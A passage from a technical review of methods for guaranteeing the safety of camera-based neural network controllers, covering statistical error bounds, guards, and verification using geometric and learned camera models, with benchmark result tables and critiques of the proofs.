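Let γ be the lowest probability that an action judged safe for the true state keeps the system safe for one more step. If the true error rates are inside their intervals, the probability of staying safe for H steps is at least

(βγ)ᴴ.

The intervals contain the true rates with a chosen probability, such as 95%, over the random choice of calibration images. The guarantee therefore includes both the probability that the model of perception is right and the probability that the system stays safe if it is. Unlike the conformal shield's theorem, this guarantee covers imperfect perception.

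In the experiments γ was 1, so the guarantee reduces to βᴴ. The table compares it with the share of 200 simulated runs that did not fail, including runs in which the guard got stuck. Runs lasted 20 steps in TaxiNet and 25 in Obstacle, a task in which an agent crosses a grid without hitting obstacles.

| Benchmark | β | Guaranteed | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 0.85 | 3.9% | 56.5% |
| TaxiNet | 0.90 | 12.2% | 74.5% |
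| TaxiNet | 0.95 | 35.8% | 66.0% |
| Obstacle | 0.85 | 1.7% | 88% |
| Obstacle | 0.90 | 7.2% | 88% |
| Obstacle | 0.95 | 27.7% | 94% |

The guarantee is valid but too weak to justify using the system. The formula assumes that every step carries the largest risk the guard allows, and compounds these risks over the whole run. To guarantee 95% safety over 20 steps, β would have to be about 0.997. A guard this strict would probably block most actions in TaxiNet, where 26.5% of runs already got stuck at a β of 0.95.

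Scarbro and Mangal also tested this guard against the conformal shield, using the earlier simulated taxiing images and assuming no distribution shift. They included a simpler guard that keeps a single belief based on the estimated error rates. The table shows some of the results:

| Guard | Setting | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal | 99.5% coverage | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
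| Conformal | 95% coverage | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Interval | β = 0.90 | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Single belief | β = 0.95 | 47% | 15% | 38% |

None of these guards would be acceptable on a real taxiway. Scarbro and Mangal emphasise that the conformal shield reduces failures mainly by blocking most runs. But a taxiing aircraft can usually stop safely, so if avoiding failures were all that mattered, the conformal shield at 99.5% coverage would be the best choice in the table. The interval guard is more useful when a system has to keep moving, because it uses earlier observations and distinguishes likely states from merely possible ones.

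The interval guard's main practical limit is the number of states. Scarbro and Mangal tried four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | States | Observations | Could the full interval guard run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 16 | 16 | Yes |
| Obstacle | 50 | 3 | Yes |
| CartPole | 82 | 82 | No |
| Refuel | 344 | 29 | No |

Refuel is a grid task in which the agent must also avoid running out of fuel. On TaxiNet, the full guard took 83 milliseconds per decision on average, compared with about 9 microseconds for the single-belief guard. A version that samples possible beliefs needs less computation and ran on all four benchmarks, but it has no guarantee because it can miss the worst belief. By comparison, Akinwande and colleagues divided their braking problem, which has only two state variables, into 10,000 cells.

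The extra computation is sometimes unnecessary. In CartPole, a single observation nearly identifies the state, and every guard that could run completed at least 97% of runs at its best setting. Obstacle is much harder, because its 50 states share only three observations. There, the interval guard failed in 5.5% of runs and got stuck in 80.5%, compared with 16% and 52.5% using a single belief.

### Bounds that depend on the state

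The interval guard needs a finite list of states, but a vehicle's position and speed are continuous. Geng and colleagues build on the earlier paper by Waite and colleagues. They return to conformal bounds on continuous errors and let the bound vary with the state. If errors reach 2 metres in only one part of a track, the system can allow for 2 metres there and much less elsewhere.

One method divides the state space into M regions. For each region, it takes the largest error that each calibration run produced there and applies the quantile formula to these maxima. The regions' allowed failure probabilities add up to α, so by the union bound, all the regional bounds hold throughout a new run with probability at least 1 − α.

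Bounding perception error by region divides the allowed failure probability, α, among regions instead of time steps. If α is 5% and is split equally among seven regions, each region's bound must hold with probability 99.3%, which takes at least 139 runs. A separate bound for each of 90 time steps would take at least 1,799 runs. Using more regions can match the pattern of errors more closely, but each region then gets a smaller share of α, which raises its bound.

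A genetic algorithm chooses where to divide the space. It starts with 1,000 random sets of cuts. In each of 100 rounds, it keeps the better half and combines and randomly alters them to make new sets. It favours cuts that give small bounds in the regions the system visits most often and in those it visits early in a run, because early uncertainty grows as the calculation proceeds. The researchers use separate runs to choose the cuts and to compute the final bounds, because cuts chosen to suit one set of runs could give bounds from those same runs that are too small for new ones.

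The next step is an ordinary reachability calculation, in which the program Verisig computes the set of all states the system could reach at each time step if the perception error stays within the bound for the current region. A real run can leave these sets only if an error exceeds its bound, so it stays inside them from beginning to end with probability at least 1 − α. If the sets contain no unsafe state, the run is safe with at least that probability. This resembles checking a perception contract, except that the error bounds come from data and may fail with probability up to α.

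Geng and colleagues tested the method on two systems with α = 0.05. The first is mountain car, a standard benchmark in which a car with a weak engine has to roll back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. A neural network estimates the car's position from an image. The second is a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, instead of a camera. For each system, the researchers simulated 4,000 runs and kept half for testing. They compared their method with an earlier one that lets the bound vary with time.

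| System | Bound varies with | Total size of reachable sets | Test runs within the bounds | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | Region (7 regions) | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Mountain car | Time | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Racing car | Region (9 regions) | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 213 hours |
| Racing car | Time | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 196 hours |

For mountain car, the size is the sum of the widths of the position ranges over 90 steps, in the benchmark's own units. The regional bounds reduced it by 21% but took over five times as long to compute, because a reachable set that crosses a boundary between regions splits into branches that Verisig must follow separately. The size also depends heavily on the number of regions. With only two, it was at least 9.496, much larger than with the time-based method.

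For the racing car, the reachable sets were only 0.5% smaller, but the guaranteed distance from the wall, a more useful result, rose from about 20 to 21 centimetres. The regional bounds held in 97.5% of test runs, more than the 95% they were designed for, so they could probably be tighter. Geng and colleagues attribute the extra coverage to the union bound.

In the mountain car test, the network trained on sharp images and then received blurred ones, so the paper describes it as a test under distribution shift. But the calibration runs had the same blur as the test runs, so the experiment did not test the bounds under conditions missing from the calibration data. It shows that the bounds can account for a network that performs badly in known conditions. If the blur had appeared only after calibration, exchangeability would have failed and the 95% guarantee would no longer have applied.

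Both papers also require the calibration runs to come from the same controller as the later runs. That is reasonable for a finished controller, but reinforcement learning keeps updating the policy, and each update can change which states the agent visits and how long it stays in them. VSRL's safety guarantee covers training as well as what follows, so an engineer who replaced its ε with one of these bounds would need new labelled runs after every update. Waite and colleagues leave to future work the case where the calibration runs come from a different controller.

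## Guarantees derived from a model of the camera

A statistical bound covers only conditions like those in its calibration data. A camera model computes the image from the physical state, so a verifier can check every image the model can produce. Researchers have used camera models to prove bounds on a perception map's errors, and to prove a whole visual policy safe without bounding those errors. These proofs apply to a real vehicle only if the real camera's images are among the model's images or close enough to them.

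### From pinhole projection to a binary image

The geometric generative model that Santa Cruz and colleagues built for training images has no learned parameters. It needs only the camera's focal length and image size, and the shape of a flat target described as a set of convex polygons. For a given camera pose, it first works out where each corner is relative to the camera. A corner X metres to the right of the camera's axis and Z metres ahead appears in column

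w/2 + fX/Z,

where w is the image width and f the focal length, both in pixels. Their camera has w = 640 and f of about 533, so a corner 0.2 metres to the right appears in column 427 from 1 metre away and in column 533 from half a metre.

The model then computes which pixels are inside each polygon. For every edge it computes a cross product, whose sign shows which side of the edge the pixel is on. The pixel is inside if all the signs agree, which happens exactly when the sum of the absolute values equals the absolute value of the sum. With cross products of −3, −5 and −2, both are 10, so the pixel is white. With −3, −5 and 2, they are 10 and 6, so the pixel is black. A neural network can compute sums and absolute values, so the whole model has the form of a network with fixed weights.

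### A certified error for untested images

Santa Cruz and colleagues train a second network, the estimator, to recover the pose from these images. They then test it on a regular grid of poses, 50 millimetres apart in position and 5 degrees apart in angle. Their theorem extends the result to the poses between the grid points. Let e be the largest error on the grid and η the grid step. Let L_g and L_p be Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast the image changes with the pose and how fast the estimate changes with the image. Finally, let δ be the largest distance between two poses that produce the same image. The error at any pose in the region is then at most

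(δ + η)(L_g L_p + 1) + e.

Leaving δ aside, the bound follows from the triangle inequality. Every pose is within η of a grid pose. Moving to that grid pose changes the image by at most L_g η, and therefore the estimate by at most L_p L_g η, while the true pose changes by at most η. The error at the grid pose is at most e, so the error at the original pose is at most e + L_p L_g η + η.

The paper applies the theorem to a road sign and to a small copy of some runway markings, using δ = 0 and L_g = 1. The last row below is not from the paper. For comparison, it gives the largest possible error from ignoring the image and always answering with the middle of the permitted region.

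| | Road sign | Runway markings |
|---|---|---|
| Grid poses | 1.58 million | 5.83 million |
| L_p | 0.1651 | 0.3976 |
| Largest grid error, e | 375 mm, 16.0° | 1,963 mm, 24.5° |
| Certified bound | 434 mm, 21.8° | 2,033 mm, 31.5° |
| Always guessing the middle | 816 mm, 45° | 1,637 mm, 20° |

The bound for the sign is loose but informative, while the one for the runway markings is worse than guessing and so has no practical value. Most of each bound comes from e, so better training would help far more than a finer grid.

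The estimator's typical errors are much smaller, but those of a standard geometric solver are smaller still. On the sign, the estimator's median position error was 57 millimetres, compared with 3.7 millimetres for the solver. However, the solver found a usable pose in only 84% of the images, and its rotation error reached 66 degrees. The sign looks the same after a third of a turn, and the solver sometimes picked the wrong orientation. The estimator avoids this mistake because the permitted region excludes those orientations.

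### A gap in the proof

The proof is flawed because no finite L_g exists for a black-and-white image. As the camera moves, a pixel stays black until an edge of the target crosses it, then turns white at once, so an arbitrarily small movement can change the image by a whole pixel. If L_g were 1 per millimetre, no movement of less than a millimetre could change any pixel. Since a camera can cross the whole region in such steps, every pose would have to produce the same image.

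The experiments could not have exposed this problem. Santa Cruz and colleagues tested the estimator on 500,000 more synthetic images, but took the poses from the same grid, where the error cannot exceed e by definition. Their value of δ also comes from the grid, where no two poses gave the same image, although two poses a hundredth of a millimetre apart usually would.

Counting pixels can probably repair the argument. The theorem measures the difference between two images as the square root of the number of pixels that differ. If the sign is half a metre away and the camera moves 50 millimetres sideways, the sign's image shifts by about 53 pixels. The sign is about 380 pixels tall at that distance, so roughly 40,000 pixels change, which gives a difference of 200. Setting L_g = 1 allows a difference of only 50. Allowing 200 raises the certified bound only slightly, from 434 to about 458 millimetres.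 A complete proof would need a pixel count for every movement between grid points, including rotations, but a program could calculate these counts because the geometry is known.

### The conditions, and a real camera

The guarantee applies only if the target is flat, has a known shape and is completely visible. The pose must be inside the chosen region, and poses that produce the same image must be close together. Noise may change only a limited number of pixels. If n pixels are wrong, the bound grows by L_p√n, so 10,000 wrong pixels, about 3% of the image, add only 17 millimetres to the bound for the sign. The increase is the same whether the wrong pixels are scattered or clustered, which is useful because real sensor errors often cluster along edges. But a large object in front of the sign, or a sudden change in lighting, can easily change more pixels than the guarantee allows.

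The region for the sign ends 1.5 metres from the camera, but a car travelling at 10 metres per second needs about 10 metres to stop. Extending the region would make poses harder to distinguish. At 40 metres, this sign would be less than 5 pixels tall, and moving a metre closer would change its height by about a tenth of a pixel. A car would need a longer lens or a much sharper image.

Santa Cruz and colleagues also tested the method with an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel rather than ordinary pictures. They combined these events into black-and-white images that showed the small runway markings along with other objects. To remove the other objects, they divided the poses into 27 cells and built a mask for each cell that keeps only the pixels the markings could cover from there. The camera recorded 1,320 frames, and they report the errors for 12 of them, all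 within the certified bounds.

This shows that the method can work on real images, but it is a weak test of the guarantee. The camera's position varied over only 20 centimetres in each of two directions, so always guessing the middle of that area would never have been wrong by more than about 14 centimetres. Santa Cruz and colleagues do not give separate bounds for the 27 cells or report how many pixels differed between the real and generated images.

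### Replacing the camera with a learned generator

A whole street is too complex to describe as a few flat polygons. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) instead learned the camera model from examples in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, using a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN). A cGAN improves two networks by training them against each other. The generator produces an image from a state and a few extra numbers called latents, and the other network learns to distinguish generated images from those in the training data.

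The example was an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second with a camera on its wing. The state was the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. The training data were 10,000 images from the X-Plane simulator, reduced to 8 by 16 pixels. Two latent variables represented whatever else changes the image, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view.

The generator's output has the same form as the controller's input, so the two networks can be joined. The combined network takes two state variables and two latent variables and returns a steering angle. Katz and colleagues divided the states into cells and used a network verifier to bound the steering angles possible in each cell. They used these bounds to compute which cells the aircraft could reach next, and repeated the process. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves close to its centre for every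 image the generator can produce.

This proof needs no error bound ε. The controller estimates the aircraft's position internally, but the estimate may be badly wrong as long as the steering remains safe. The rule still applies to the true state, requiring the aircraft to stay within 10 metres of the centreline.

### Keeping the calculated sets small

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) identifies two reasons why this method often fails to prove safe systems safe. One is that, within each step, it bounds the state and the control command separately, although the command depends on the state. Suppose a position p is between −1 and 1, and the controller moves it by −0.5p. The range of possible positions then shrinks to between −0.5 and 0.5. But if the verifier adds the separate bounds on the position and the movement, which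 is between −0.5 and 0.5, the calculated range grows to between −1.5 and 1.5.

The other loss occurs between steps, when the method replaces the calculated set with all the grid cells it touches. This adds the uncovered part of any cell the set only partly covers, and the excess accumulates.

Cai and colleagues reduced the first loss by including the equations of motion in the network, so that the verifier bounds the next state directly. They reduced the second by unrolling the loop, joining several copies of the generator, controller and equations of motion into one large network and bounding several steps together. On the taxiing problem, the old method settled on a set 175% larger than theirs. Their method is the earlier one that left 38% of the starting cells undecided on the greyscale braking benchmark.

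### Latents with a physical meaning

The latents in that benchmark have no physical meaning. For the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues built a generator whose only latent is the sun's altitude, from 0 to 90 degrees. They trained it on CARLA images labelled with the distance, speed and sun altitude. The state determines the layout of the image, and the latent can only rescale and shift the brightness of whole channels. The generator has about 29,000 parameters and trains in half a minute.

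During verification, the sun may have a different altitude in every frame. This is unrealistic, but it only makes safety harder to prove, so any proof remains valid.

On each cell, their procedure starts with the method that takes the least computation. It first simulates the car to look for a crash, then uses forward analysis to bound the states the car could reach. If those bounds are too loose, it tightens them and splits the cell into smaller ones. It then applies symbolic analysis, which unrolls the loop as Cai and colleagues did. The last method, backward analysis, proves a cell safe if, at some intermediate step, none of the states that forward analysis allows could lead to a crash.

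The table shows how many of the 10,000 cells each method decided.

| Outcome | Greyscale | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation found a crash | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Proved safe by forward analysis | 2,208 | 305 |
| Proved safe by tightening and splitting | 551 | 156 |
| Proved safe by symbolic analysis | 3 | 0 |
| Proved safe by backward analysis | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Undecided | 0 | 1,825 |

Backward analysis contributed most, while symbolic analysis decided almost nothing. Akinwande and colleagues have not found out why. When they reported the results, their program had analysed only three of the undecided colour cells. They estimate that finishing the analysis would take about 3,600 GPU hours, compared with 550 so far.

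### Resolved does not mean safe

Akinwande and colleagues call a cell resolved if they have either proved it safe or found a crash in it. They resolved 82% of the colour cells, but proved only 47% safe. A verifier could resolve every cell for a car with no brakes and prove almost none of them safe. The resolved share therefore measures how well the verifier works, and the proved share is what matters to a passenger. A cell with a crash may still contain safe starting states, because a single crash rules out the whole cell.

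The best results also come from different systems. The complete greyscale result uses the older cGAN from Cai and colleagues, whose latents have no physical meaning. The colour result uses the generator with the sun latent, but Akinwande and colleagues replaced the benchmark's perception network with one that is easier to verify. In a separate comparison, ten hours of computing proved 120 cells safe with the replacement and 10 with a network of the original design and size. But the original design was more accurate, with an average distance error of 0.17 metres compared with 0.38 for the replacement. A designer may therefore have to choose between a more accurate network and one that is easier to prove safe.

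Akinwande and colleagues also do not claim that their proofs account for rounding errors in the software that computes the bounds, which leaves a small numerical gap.

### What other camera models assume

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* uses a model that generates one image per state, and its bounds on how safely the system behaves are 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a cGAN. Part of this improvement is real, because meaningless latents can produce images that no camera would take, which the verifier then has to cover. But leaving out scene variation, to which Akinwande and colleagues object, also narrows the bounds without making the car safer. In the paper's three simple control tasks, the model leaves out no scene variation, because a program draws the scene from the state.

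*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* divides the scene into parts and moves each according to a known rule, instead of using a learned generator. In Acrobot, a simulated arm with two links, the first link rotates about a fixed point, and the second rotates while moving with the end of the first. The method bounds the colour of each pixel over a range of angles, then combines the parts into one image. These bounds contain every image that the rules can produce, so there is no learning error. However, the method assumes that the scene consists entirely of known parts that move in known ways, which is false if a shadow or a passing bird appears.

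Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, allow for an imperfect image generator. They assume that for every state and viewing condition, some choice of latents gives an image within ε of the real one, where ε limits the difference between the two images, not an error in position. The verifier considers every image within ε of a generated one. If the assumption holds, the states it calculates include all the real ones.

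The guarantee is "semi-probabilistic" because it covers the worst case over images but holds only with some probability over starting states. Ma and colleagues draw 2,000 starting states at random, verify each one, and apply Hoeffding's inequality, which Hsieh and colleagues also used in their conformance tests. At 95% confidence, this subtracts about 3 percentage points from the share of starting states that pass, so the guaranteed probability is about 97% even if all of them pass.

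The methods differ mainly in what has to be true of the real camera:

| Method | Images considered for each state | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Santa Cruz and colleagues | One calculated image, with a limited number of wrong pixels | The target's shape is known, and noise stays within the limit |
| Katz and colleagues | All images the latents can produce | The camera produces no others |
| Akinwande and colleagues, colour version | One image for each sun altitude | Only the sun's altitude changes the image, and the generator is exact |
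| *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* | One | The state alone determines the image, and the generator is exact |
| *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* | One, built from moving parts | The scene contains only those parts, moving by known rules |
| Ma and colleagues | All images within ε of a generated one | Every real image is within ε of one of them |

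Ma and colleagues state the assumption most honestly, because theirs includes a number, ε, that someone could try to measure. However, they report no measured value of ε for either of their simulators or for a small physical race car, whose generator they adapted using 400 labelled photographs. They write that the assumption amounts to having enough training data and a sufficiently expressive generator. This is too optimistic, because the limit must hold for every image, and a good fit to a sample of images does not guarantee that.

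### What held-out frames can establish

Researchers usually judge a generator on images held out of its training data. Akinwande and colleagues use root-mean-square pixel error and structural similarity, a score that compares local patterns and equals 1 for identical images. On the colour benchmark, their generator had an error of 0.118 and a similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.191 and 0.49 for the earlier generator.

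This is good evidence that the new generator imitates CARLA better, although the comparison favours it somewhat. The new generator received the sun altitude of each frame, while the older generator's latents stayed at the middle of their range. The older generator's training images are also unpublished, so they may have looked different from the test frames.

The scores do not show that the generator gets the important pixels right. The distant ladder covers 4 of the 1,024 pixels. If it differs from the background by half the brightness range, a generator that left out only the ladder would have a pixel error of 0.03, and the controller would receive an image of an empty road. That error is about a quarter of the one above.

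The results in *Action-Guided Reachability* confirm that pixel error can be misleading. In the mountain car task, a generator trained only to reproduce images had a slightly lower pixel error than one also trained to make the controller act as it would on the real image. But the average error in the controller's action was 0.248 with the first generator and 0.018 with the second. Matching the actions is closer to what a safety proof needs, but it ties the generator to one controller, because a new controller may respond to details that the generator never learned to reproduce.

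Held-out frames also come from the same source as the training frames, which in Akinwande and colleagues' test was a single simulated town where only the sun varied. The 2,487 test frames came from 50 drives, and frames from the same drive are far from independent. Even if the generator had been accurate throughout all 50 drives, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails in less than about 6% of similar drives. More drives like these would not show how it performs in rain or with a real camera.

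### Bounding the remaining difference

A verifier can allow for a measured gap between generated and real images, as in Ma and colleagues' theorem, but a limit ε on pixel differences may be too coarse to be useful. The colour generator's error of 0.118 corresponds to a typical distance of about 6.5 between a generated and a real image, measured over all 3,072 pixel values, so ε would probably have to be at least that large. Erasing an obstacle of about 40 pixels, with a contrast of 0.6 in all three colours, changes an image by about the same amount. The verifier would then have to cover images in which such an obstacle has vanished, and it could prove very little about braking.

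A limit on the difference in actions seems more promising. Suppose the real image and some generated image for the same state always lead to braking commands within 0.1 of each other, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the braking benchmark, this changes the deceleration by at most 0.54 metres per second squared. Stopping from 20 metres per second under full braking would then take about 27.1 metres instead of 25.2. Akinwande and colleagues already include a term for such disturbances in their equations, but set it to zero.

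Someone would still have to establish the 0.1. In *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate a similar quantity for a robot arm whose camera has shifted slightly. For each calibration run, they draw a random camera position and record the largest change in any commanded action. Conformal prediction then gives a limit on this change that holds for a new run with a chosen probability. The same calculation could compare real images with generated ones, given enough labelled runs with the real camera. The proof would then be only as strong as this statistical bound and subject to the same limits on calibration data.

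A system can also check part of the premise while it runs. After Santa Cruz and colleagues' estimator outputs a pose, their detector generates images for nearby poses and accepts the camera's image only if one of them matches closely enough. This should reject many images that the model cannot produce, such as one of a sign half hidden by a branch. But a scene that differs from the model can still produce a matching image. A half-size copy of the sign at half the distance produces exactly the same pixels, so the detector would accept the image and the estimator would output twice the true distance.
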